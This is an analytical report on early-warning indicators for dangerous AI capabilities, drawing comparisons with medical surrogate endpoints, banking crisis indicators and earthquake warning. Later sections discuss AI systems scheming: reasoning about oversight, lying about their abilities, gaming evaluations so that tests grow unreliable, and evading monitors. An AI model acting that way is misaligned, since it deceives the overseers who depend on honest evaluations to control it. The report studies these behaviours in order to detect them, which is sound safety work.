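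Counts of rare catastrophes can't give a useful warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious biological attack happens on average once in 50 years, and that AI doubles the rate to once in 25. The chance of no attack in the next five years is then $e^{-0.1}$, or 90 percent, without AI and $e^{-0.2}$, or 82 percent, with it, so five years without an attack would be almost equally likely either way. At least one attack would be 1.9 times as likely at the higher rate, so even an attack would be only weak evidence that AI had raised the risk, unless investigators could trace how the attacker had used AI.

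## Do medicine, banking and earthquake warning show the same trade-off?

AI has caused too few serious harms for anyone to check which indicators would have predicted them. Doctors, bank supervisors and seismologists have seen the events they worry about many times, so they can compare their signals with what followed. If upstream signals are always earlier and vaguer, that pattern should appear in their records.

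### Measuring a marker instead of deaths

A trial to find out whether a drug saves lives often has to follow many patients for years. Survival also depends on much besides the drug, as DeMets, Psaty and Fleming note in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, and this makes the drug's effect harder to see. Researchers can finish sooner if they measure something that changes earlier, such as blood pressure or tumour size. A marker that stands in for the outcome patients care about is called a *surrogate endpoint*.

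Measuring an earlier indicator can make a clinical trial much smaller. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a trial of finasteride, a drug that might prevent prostate cancer. Showing an effect on symptoms or deaths could have taken more than 50,000 men, and counting positive biopsies instead cut that number by a factor of three. But about 30 percent of men over 50 have prostate cancer without symptoms, while only 9 percent develop clinical disease and fewer than 3 percent develop a fatal one. The drug could therefore prevent many positive biopsies without saving a life. A cancer found by biopsy may or may not become fatal, much as a large training run may or may not produce a dangerous capability.

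Correlation with the outcome is not enough to make a marker a good substitute. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a stricter criterion: a test of whether the treatment affects the marker must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice, the marker has to be correlated with the outcome and has to capture the whole effect of the treatment. If $Z$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome, the second requirement is

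$$P(T\mid S,Z)=P(T\mid S).$$

This means that two patients with the same marker reading have the same prospects, whether or not they took the drug. The data processing inequality assumes the same condition, with the treatment at the start of the chain and the marker in the middle. Fleming and DeMets say that researchers can usually verify the correlation easily, but not the second requirement. Molenberghs et al. (2002) add that the two requirements are equivalent to Prentice's definition only when the outcome is binary.

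Fleming and DeMets list four ways a marker can fail. The marker may be a by-product of the disease that plays no part in causing the outcome. The disease may harm patients by several routes, and the drug may block only the one that runs through the marker. The drug may also work by a route that bypasses the marker, so an effective drug appears ineffective. Most important, in their view, the drug may have effects unrelated to the disease.

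### The drugs that steadied the heartbeat

People with irregular beats in the heart's lower chambers have almost four times the risk of dying from cardiac complications, and cardiologists expected that suppressing these beats after a heart attack would save lives. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed them effectively. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drugs for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, although no trial had shown that they reduced deaths, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them.

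The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this on patients who had survived a heart attack. It randomly assigned only people whose irregular beats one of the drugs had already suppressed, so the marker had improved in every participant. The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early because too many patients were dying. According to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study*, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), after an average of ten months. Sudden deaths, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives one-year survival as 90 percent on the drugs and 95 percent on placebo.

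The marker was far off. By a rough calculation, if the irregular beats had caused the whole fourfold risk and the drugs had removed it, about 7 of the 755 patients would have died.

Other heart drugs also improved the measure they targeted but increased deaths. Quinidine kept 50 percent of patients with atrial fibrillation in a normal rhythm for a year, against 25 percent without it, but raised the death rate from 0.8 to 2.9 percent. Milrinone helped failing hearts pump more blood, but 29 percent of the patients who took it died, against 23 percent on placebo.

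Noise along the causal chain is a poor explanation for these results. Noise might have hidden a real benefit or exaggerated a small one, but the marker in CAST pointed in the wrong direction, probably because the drugs opened another pathway to death that a count of irregular beats did not measure. Irregular beats were still a good warning sign in people who had not taken the drugs, but they became misleading once doctors acted on them.

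Cholesterol shows that a marker can be reliable for one treatment and unreliable for another. Fleming and DeMets report an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by 10 percent on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent, and total deaths rose by 1 percent. In a later Scandinavian trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25 percent and total deaths by 30 percent. The larger drop in cholesterol may account for part of the difference, but it does not explain why the older treatments raised deaths from other causes. Cholesterol is equally far from death on the causal chain in both cases, but the treatments differed in how much they affected deaths by other routes.

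In medicine, then, the upstream signal comes earlier but is a less reliable guide to survival than counting deaths. Causal distance alone does not determine how unreliable it is. The same problem could arise in AI if developers target the score itself, because training a model to do badly on a hacking test might leave its ability to hack intact.

Medicine has a better record than AI because its researchers can randomly assign a treatment and count deaths, an undisputed outcome, across dozens of drugs. They know less about mechanisms, and Fleming and DeMets say they can only speculate about why each marker failed. In the closest AI equivalent, the laboratory trial with 153 novices, researchers had to count completed laboratory tasks because they could not count attacks.

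### Two signals from one credit boom

Bank supervisors can't randomly assign crises, but they have decades of quarterly data from many countries. They watch two indicators in particular. The *credit-to-GDP gap* is the difference between a country's ratio of private debt to GDP and its long-term trend. The *debt service ratio* is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments. The credit gap is further upstream on the same causal chain, because rapid lending leads to higher repayments later, and heavy repayments leave borrowers and their banks vulnerable.

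Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation that serves central banks, compare indicators using a score called the *area under the curve* (AUC). The curve plots the share of crises caught against the false-alarm rate at every possible alarm level. The AUC equals the probability that the indicator is higher in a randomly chosen quarter before a crisis than in a randomly chosen quiet quarter. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

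Drehmann and Juselius (2014), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, found that the credit gap is the best indicator at longer horizons and the debt service ratio is the best at shorter ones. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, found that the credit gap performed best from five to two years before a crisis in data from 26 countries. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann (2018), in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, give the scores quarter by quarter for 19 crises with complete data.

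| Time before the crisis | Credit-to-GDP gap | Debt service ratio | Property prices relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| 1 year | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 2 years | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 3 years | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Upstream signals are not always less accurate. The credit gap does worse than the debt service ratio only in the last months before a crisis, and three years ahead it does better, 0.77 against 0.69. Aldasoro and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two indicators, so the safest reading is that the upstream one is little or no less accurate.

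This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which compares credit growth with the repayments it eventually causes. Three years before a crisis, many of those repayments are not yet due, and a supervisor who waited for them would lose the lead time. Of the readings available on a given day, the upstream one may give the most recent information about what is coming.

Property prices, by contrast, are most useful about two years before a crisis. They stop giving a signal in the final year because they have usually slowed or begun to fall by then. A supervisor looking at them one quarter before a crisis could easily conclude that the danger had passed.

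The evidence on timing supports the claim better. Aldasoro and colleagues count an alarm as correct if a crisis follows within three years. With the alarm set at 9 percentage points above trend, the credit gap caught 80 percent of 30 crises. With the alarm set at 1.8 points above its long-run average, the debt service ratio caught 68 percent of 28. Their published ratios of false alarms to correct ones imply false-alarm rates of about 21 percent for the credit gap and 15 percent for the debt service ratio. The credit gap's rate is higher mainly because it often signals five to seven years ahead, which the three-year rule counts as an error. So the upstream signal was less precise about when a crisis would come, even when one did follow.

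The gap can also stop signalling danger too soon. In the Netherlands it did so in 2004, after signalling danger since 1998, but the crisis came in 2008. A long boom raises the trend itself, so the gap shrinks even if the debt remains.

Scores depend heavily on how a researcher defines the target event. Drehmann and Juselius's 2012 draft, *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, reports a preliminary AUC of 0.93 for the credit gap when an alarm counts as correct if a crisis follows at any point within five years. When each quarter is scored separately, the AUC fluctuates around 0.80. Predicting a crisis within a five-year window is easier, but less useful to a supervisor who has to decide when to raise banks' capital requirements.

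Thirty crises are a small sample, and not all of them are independent. Of the 19 crises in the table, 12 belong to the global financial crisis that began in 2007. More than three years ahead, the credit gap predicts crises in emerging economies barely better than chance, and Drehmann and Tsatsaronis had at most ten such crises to work with. The mechanism is plausible but loosely specified, since no formal model underlies the choice of indicator.

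Even so, banking supervisors can calculate how often each indicator gives a false alarm, because their data include years without a crisis. As a rule of thumb, a crisis follows about half the time after an indicator passes its alarm level. Nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for a compute threshold, because there is no agreed list of the events it should have predicted.

Bank supervisors also face a version of the CAST problem. Basel III, the international banking rules, uses the credit gap as a guide to when banks should build up extra capital. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis point out that if this works, crises will follow large gaps less often and the indicator will seem to get worse. They regard that as a success. An AI threshold that triggered effective safeguards would also seem to become less reliable, and an outsider would find it hard to tell a warning that prevented harm from a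 false alarm.

### Fourteen seconds or less than one

Earthquake warning works on a scale of seconds. Instruments near the source detect the first, usually weak, waves and send an alert that travels faster than the strong shaking. *The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) calculates the longest warning possible from a system that measures the earthquake perfectly and sends alerts without delay.

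Each user of the system chooses the level of shaking at which to receive an alert, as a percentage of the acceleration of gravity, $g$. Shaking of 2 percent of $g$ is light, and 10 percent is strong. Large and small earthquakes start in the same way, so their final size can't be predicted from the first moments. The system has to wait until the earthquake has grown large enough to produce the chosen level of shaking where the user is.

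Minson and colleagues estimate how long an earthquake takes to reach its final size from

$$T_d=\left(\frac{8.47\,M_0}{\Delta\sigma\,\beta^3}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Here $M_0$ is the seismic moment, a measure of the earthquake's size. The stress drop $\Delta\sigma$, which is the stress the earthquake releases, is set at 5 megapascals, and the speed of the strong waves, $\beta$, at 3.5 kilometres a second. The formula gives a duration of 8 seconds for a magnitude 6.7 earthquake and 37 seconds for magnitude 8. Because the release of energy tends to rise and fall symmetrically, the system can estimate the final size about halfway through, after 4 seconds for the smaller earthquake and 18 for the larger.

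Strong waves reach someone 65 kilometres away after about 19 seconds. Shaking of 10 percent of $g$ at that distance takes an earthquake of about magnitude 8, so an alert set to that level can't go out until about 18 seconds have passed, which leaves less than a second of warning. A person who asks for alerts at 2 percent of $g$ gets much more warning. Magnitude 6.7 is enough to produce that much shaking even at 100 kilometres, so at 65 kilometres the alert goes out within 4 seconds and leaves at least 14.

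Gaining those seconds means sending many alerts for shaking that does no damage. Four seconds into an earthquake, the system can't tell whether it will stop at magnitude 6.7 or grow to 8. Earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each whole step in magnitude, so only about one in 20 of those that reach 6.7 will go on to reach 8. The other 19 alerts are false if the target event is a collapsing roof, but correct if it is any noticeable shaking.

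A better estimate of magnitude would not remove the problem. Shaking typically varies by a factor of two around the predicted level, according to *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2017). If that is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, a place predicted to shake at 5 percent of $g$ has about a 16 percent chance of shaking at 10 percent or more. A user who is alerted only when the prediction reaches 10 percent would get no alert in those cases. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) found that missed alerts are more common than false ones even when the system knows the earthquake's magnitude and location exactly. It concluded that alerting well below the level that causes damage gives the best results overall, despite the many false alerts.

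That advice depends on false alerts doing little harm. USGS's *Earthquake early warning new study examines safety potentials and limits* mentions taking cover under a table, slowing trains and putting down dangerous chemicals, all of which do little harm if the shaking turns out to be weak. Waiting for certainty can leave people with no warning. *Investigating the potential effectiveness of earthquake early warning across Europe* reports a simulation in which fewer than 1 percent of the sites with shaking of at least 10 percent of $g$ had a positive median lead time.

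Seismologists have by far the best record of the three fields. Minson and colleagues checked their assumptions about arrival times against 48,841 recordings from 1,875 earthquakes. Wave speeds also come from well-understood physics. But in 35 percent of the recordings, shaking passed 2 percent of $g$ before the strong waves arrived, so some users would get less warning than the calculation suggests.

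### Moving the alarm or changing the signal

The earthquake results resemble the claimed trade-off between early and precise warning because the two users set their alarms at different thresholds, not because of causal distance. Both users rely on the same estimate of the same growing earthquake, and the same causal links connect the earthquake to the shaking where they are.

Supervisors also face this choice when they set the alarm level for a single indicator. In a British example from Aldasoro and colleagues, an alarm level of 9 points for the credit gap would have caught the crises of 1991 and 2007, with some false alarms in between. A level above 11.5 would have cut the false alarms but missed the 2007 crisis, while a level below 9 would only have added false alarms.

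An invented example separates the two effects. Suppose a downstream indicator's readings have a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 when no event follows and 1.5 when one does. An upstream indicator has the same standard deviation, but its readings average only 1 before an event because more noise lies between it and the event.

| Indicator | Alarm level | Events caught | False-alarm rate | AUC |
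|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream | 1.5 | 50% | 7% | 0.86 |
| Downstream | 0.5 | 84% | 31% | 0.86 |
| Upstream | 0 | 84% | 50% | 0.76 |

Lowering the alarm threshold on the downstream indicator catches more events but raises the false-alarm rate from 7 to 31 percent. The AUC stays at 0.86 because it is calculated across all thresholds. Switching to the upstream indicator while still catching 84 percent of events raises the false-alarm rate from 31 to 50 percent and lowers the AUC. Only this second increase is due to causal distance. Comparing the first row with the third therefore overstates the effect of distance, because more than half of the rise from 7 to 50 percent comes from the lower threshold.

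Arguments about AI thresholds often confuse the effect of changing the alarm level with the effect of using a more distant indicator. The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP and the American one of $10^{26}$ are two alarm levels on the same indicator. The lower one gives earlier notice but flags more harmless models, and this would be true even if training compute predicted danger as well as a good hacking test does. Replacing the FLOP count with a hacking test changes the indicator. To measure how much accuracy is lost with distance, one would have to compare the FLOP count and the hacking test at alarm levels that catch the same share of dangerous models, or compare their AUCs.

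Either comparison needs many models, some that reached the target event and some that didn't. Real attacks are too rare and too poorly recorded for this. Researchers could start with an event that several models have already reached, such as taking over one of AISI's simulated networks, and test how well training compute, loss and benchmark results predict it. Taking over a simulated network would still be only a surrogate endpoint for harm.

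## Can an indicator be both early and specific?

An indicator is both early and specific if it changes long before the target event and is tied more closely to that event than to others. Training compute changes early but contributes to everything a model learns, while a test of the finished ability is specific but late. Researchers have looked for better indicators in the circuits that form inside a model during training, in the simpler skills that a dangerous ability requires, and in training data from a single field.

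### A circuit that forms first

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a July 2026 preprint by Gunner Levi Howe, contains the most direct test. It studies induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared before. If a text contains "7 4 9" and later "7 4", a model with this ability predicts 9. Small transformers do this with two units of their attention mechanism, called heads. A previous-token head in the first layer marks each position with the token before it. An induction head in the second layer looks for an earlier position marked with the current token, 4, and copies the token there, 9. The induction head depends on those marks, so the previous-token head has to form first.

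Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed, yet induction appeared between step 5,650 and step 7,400. Howe compared two alarms. One went off when the previous-token head reached a fixed strength. The other used training loss, and Howe gave it an advantage by choosing the loss level that worked best in hindsight.

The two alarms ranked the runs equally well, each with a rank correlation of 0.977 between the time of the alarm and the arrival of induction, where 1 would mean that the models reached induction in exactly the order of their alarms. But the circuit alarm gave a median of 975 steps of warning, about 15 percent of the run, while the loss alarm gave a median of 50 and at worst came 25 steps after induction had arrived. Loss also reflects everything else a model learns, so Howe could link that particular loss level to induction only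 by already knowing when induction had arrived.

The circuit also allowed forecasts with a stated margin of error. Howe used 15 of the runs to set a window about 300 steps wide, and induction appeared within that window in all of the other 15. The same rule worked in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 in a new language.

To count false alarms, Howe included runs in which induction could not develop. Ten runs used training text without any repetition, and five used single-layer models, which can't perform induction. None set off the alarm. In the runs without repetition, this was partly because the language was so simple that a previous-token head had no use, and the models never formed one.

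Howe therefore built a harder language, in which the previous token helps determine the next one. This made a previous-token head useful whether or not induction followed, and the alarm went off in all ten blocked runs. Howe then required two signals at the same evaluation: the circuit and the first small gains in copying repeated text. With this rule, no blocked run set off the alarm, and the median warning was 1,900 steps in the runs where induction developed.

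The alarms with the right combination of signals were never false in the 33 blocked runs, but their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 percent. Howe designed all 33 runs, and the preprint has a single author. The models were small enough to train on one consumer graphics card, and the experiment covers only one ability, whose mechanism other researchers had already worked out.

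The fixed warning of 975 steps also failed when the training method changed. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, made the gap between alarm and induction 2.27 times as long. Howe found that a proportional rule, in which induction arrives at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, fitted 80 runs much better. Under this rule, an alarm at step 5,000 would mean induction at about step 5,950, and probably between 5,550 and 6,800. The rule held in all five runs at a new learning rate, but nobody knows why the ratio is about 1.19.

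If the same proportion held in a 90-day training run, and a dangerous ability arrived on the last day, the alarm would go off on about day 76. Two weeks is enough time for a developer to prepare tests and tighten security, but very little for a government. A government could have seen the chip orders a year or more earlier, but they would not have indicated that the ability was coming.

Internal signals can also be accurate without being early. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies models that begin to misbehave widely after further training on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice. Every ten training steps, the monitor measures how far a model's internal activity has moved along seven directions, including honesty and power-seeking. It missed about 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged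 about 5 of 251 safe ones.

Yet the monitor's median lead time was zero. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the misbehaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. The monitor seems to detect the change itself rather than something that has to happen first. It is still useful because reading a model's internal activity takes much less compute than testing its behaviour at every checkpoint.

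### Skills that a dangerous ability requires

Howe's precursor is part of a model's machinery, but testers can also look for precursory capabilities, the skills a dangerous ability requires. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, adapted the idea from event trees, which nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs locksmithing, which requires precision and a knowledge of locks. Before any of that, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools.

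Their worked example for AI is scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals that its developers don't share. In an early step, the system can reason about itself. Later, it can reason that people oversee it, and then that it is less likely to reach its goals if those people discover them. Near the end it can lie about its own abilities, and finally it can do so under strong oversight. Pistillo and Stix want developers to report each step to a government AI safety institute as soon as internal tests find it, rather than at release.

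Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) claims that a list of precursory capabilities would give clearer early warning and make it easier to agree on when safeguards are due. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the lead time or false-alarm rate of any capability on such a list.

The trade-off between early and specific warning can reappear within the list. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 models can break into a well-defended company network. All ten can write working code, but so can 590 others. All ten can find unknown flaws in unfamiliar software, but only 30 others can. An alarm based on coding would come first, but its false-alarm rate would be 60 percent, compared with 3 percent for an alarm based on finding flaws. Pistillo and Stix point out that the thief's hand-eye coordination is necessary for many activities, whereas locksmithing is much closer to the burglary.

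We learn more from a model lacking a necessary skill than from a model having it. In this example, the 400 models that can't write working code can't break into the network either. But this inference works only if the skill is necessary, and a model with good hacking software may not need a skill that a human hacker would.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* considers several objections to a standard list of precursors: abilities may emerge too fast for anyone to list the steps, experts may never agree on which steps lead to catastrophe, and an international standard usually takes about three years to write. The paper replies that companies could begin with the steps experts already agree on and leave the rest until later. That would produce a usable list sooner, but the list would probably be strongest on the dangers people already understand.

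METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the best, uses simple tests mainly to rule dangers out. The developer sets "pre-hazard thresholds" on these benchmarks, well below the scores of human experts and leading models. One suggested benchmark, ProtocolQA, asks about laboratory protocols. METR lists reference scores of 79 percent for a human expert and 57.4 percent for GPT-4o, and leaves the threshold blank. A model that reaches any threshold must undergo much more thorough testing.

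Raising an alarm when any one test is positive increases the false-alarm rate. If four independent tests each have a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, about 19 percent of harmless models would fail at least one. That rate is reasonable when an alarm leads only to more tests, and METR acknowledges that simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for risky abilities.

The template also asks developers to publish two scores for each dangerous ability. One is the score below which they are confident a model lacks the ability, and the other is their best estimate of what a model with the ability would score. The gap between the two shows how imprecise the benchmark is, which a single threshold would not show.

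### Early signs that AI is speeding up AI research

When the danger is AI speeding up AI progress, the early sign is a smaller speedup. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a self-described rough research note, is about AI that triples a company's pace of software progress compared with 2020 to 2023. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability used to halve every 12 months, it would then halve every four.

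Forethought proposes that companies pause development, unless strong safeguards are in place, when either of two signs appears. One is that the company's pace of progress has already doubled, with three years' worth made in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. The other is that AI can do many research tasks on its own, which the company could check with a set of about ten tasks. Forethought added the task test because, in a sudden acceleration, the pace could go from double to triple before anyone had measured the doubling.

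The measurement is slow even when the acceleration is fairly gradual, because an average over 18 months lags behind the current pace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pace doubles every year. If it is now $s$ times the old pace, its average over the last $w$ years is

$$\bar{s}=s\,\frac{1-2^{-w}}{w\ln 2}.$$

Over 18 months, the average is $0.62s$. When the average reaches 2, the current pace is 3.2 times the old one, and the alarm comes after the event it was meant to predict. If the pace doubles every two years instead, the alarm comes about five months before the event.

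Forethought allows a shorter measurement, a year's progress in six months, when AI is very likely the cause. On the faster path, this gives about four months of warning, but a lucky run of discoveries could produce the same result. Only the company could make either measurement well, since outside estimates of algorithmic progress differ by more than a factor of ten.

### Training data from a single field

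Unlike general compute, training data can indicate a specific domain, since a model trained on no text about viruses should have little knowledge of them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with and without biology text that could help someone make a weapon. One version of the filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 to 9 percent of the total. Another passed those documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones.

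They measured the result with questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original multiple-choice test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Random guessing scores about 25 percent on either format in the table.

| | Unfiltered model | Filtered models |
|---|---|---|
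| Training compute | $3.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | Nearly the same |
| Biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0–36.8% |
| Biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4–26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2–44.8% |

A FLOP count would not distinguish these models, and their general knowledge was about the same. But the filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder biology format. A record of the training data would have predicted that difference before training began.

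Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data with medical content filtered out, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous field. When they filtered individual tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to a 30-fold cut in compute. Both gaps grew with model size, so total compute became a worse guide to medical ability as the models got larger.

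Both experiments tested the effect of missing data, but a warning would have to come from data that a developer adds. If a company bought a large collection of virology data, or hundreds of simulated company networks for its models to practise on, the purchase would point to one field before training started. METR's template uses a simple version of this idea, since its light-touch rules apply only to models without special training on chemical or biological data. Nobody seems to have tested whether such purchases predict dangerous abilities, and there is even less evidence for practice environments than for text.

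The signal could easily miss an ability. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* learned biology from a general collection of text, without any unusual purchase. A model might also learn to hack from ordinary code, which no developer would remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as willingness to comply with harmful requests.

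A model can also get knowledge after training. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a search tool could supply much of what the filter removed. Adding the knowledge by further training was harder. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology. That training took about 17 hours on two chips, which is far below any compute threshold. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the bottleneck, since the biology benchmark and its companion data sets cost over $200,000 to make. If so, it would be better to track data than compute for this pathway.

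### What each signal needs

| Signal | What people must already know | Cases without the ability | What can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal circuit | Which circuit the ability requires | 33 small training runs | A new use for the circuit, or a new training method |
| Precursor skill | Which skills are truly necessary | None collected | Tools that replace the skill |
| Faster software progress | The normal pace | None collected | Sudden acceleration, or faster progress without AI |
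| Data from one field | Which data teaches the ability | Filtered models | Search tools, or knowledge in general text |

Induction is unusual because researchers know how it works. Nobody has found an equivalent circuit for planning an attack on a company network. Such an ability may depend on many circuits that also serve harmless purposes, as the previous-token head did in Howe's harder language.

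Cases in which the ability never arrives are also scarce, because a developer trains one very large model and has no copy that was prevented from gaining the ability. Howe suggests making such copies by removing the training data an ability needs. O'Brien and colleagues have done something close to this for biology and published their filtered models, most of them with checkpoints from different points in training. Researchers looking for an internal precursor of biological knowledge could check whether it stays absent in those models. The models are small and know little biology even without the filter, so finding the precursor absent would be encouraging but far from conclusive.

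Almost all the evidence for these signals is in the developer's records, so a government with no right to inspect those records gets no early warning, as with training loss. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers say they filter their training data, but none says precisely what it removed or how it checked the result.

Reducing a signal's false alarms can make it less reliable when training methods change. Howe studied 466 runs in which models first memorised their training examples and only much later learned the general rule. A forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 training steps, with false alarms kept to 5 percent or less. When Howe changed the training method, the median warning fell to zero, because the new method altered the measurements that had prevented false alarms in harmless runs. A simpler signal still gave warning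 after the change but was more prone to false alarms. Since developers change their methods with almost every model, an alarm calibrated on one model may fail on the next without anyone noticing.

### When developers know what is watched

A developer could avoid an alarm in a different way for each signal. It could describe virology papers as general science data, or train on the answers of another company's model instead of buying the data. If it used METR's template, it could fill in the blanks with generous thresholds, although the template has it consult an outside auditor. Nobody has documented a developer doing any of these things.

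O'Brien and colleagues found direct evidence that a model can score low on a test without lacking the knowledge. They compared their filtered models with an unfiltered model that had undergone circuit breaking, a later treatment that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Both kinds of model scored low on the biology questions. The researchers then trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles unrelated to weapons. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge, but the model with circuit breaking quickly recovered it.

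A regulator who saw only the scores could not have told these models apart, but seeing the training data or training the models a little further before testing them would have shown which ones to worry about. Similarly, under METR's template, a developer trying to show that a model can't do a task has to make the kind of effort a malicious person with the full model might make, including further training on harmful tasks.

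Models could also hide what they can do. In Pistillo and Stix's list for scheming, the later steps include lying about abilities and gaming evaluations without being noticed. A system that has reached those steps can give false answers on the tests for them, so the tests become less reliable as the danger gets closer. Tests for the early steps don't have this problem, but many harmless models would pass them. Monitors that read a model's internal activity, such as Nghiem and colleagues', may be harder to fool because they don't depend on what the model writes.

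### Dangers that nobody has named

All these signals require someone to have named the danger first. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which lists the risks it tests for, in December 2023, when GPT-4 was its latest model. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* points out that by January 2025, OpenAI's newer models had shown signs of scheming, which the framework did not cover. Nobody working from that list would have tested for the precursors of scheming.

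Broad indicators can respond to a danger that nobody has listed, though they can't show what it is. METR's template includes a threshold for general ability, based on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, alongside its thresholds for particular dangers. A model that crosses the general threshold has to go through thorough testing even if its scores on biology and hacking are low. But that testing also mostly covers dangers already on a list.

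An internal alarm that worked for any new ability would solve this problem, and Howe tried to build one. It looked for a general pattern in a model's internal activity, without using the correct answers to the task. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, far more than any signal for a particular ability. But it gave false alarms in new runs, and it had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training method.
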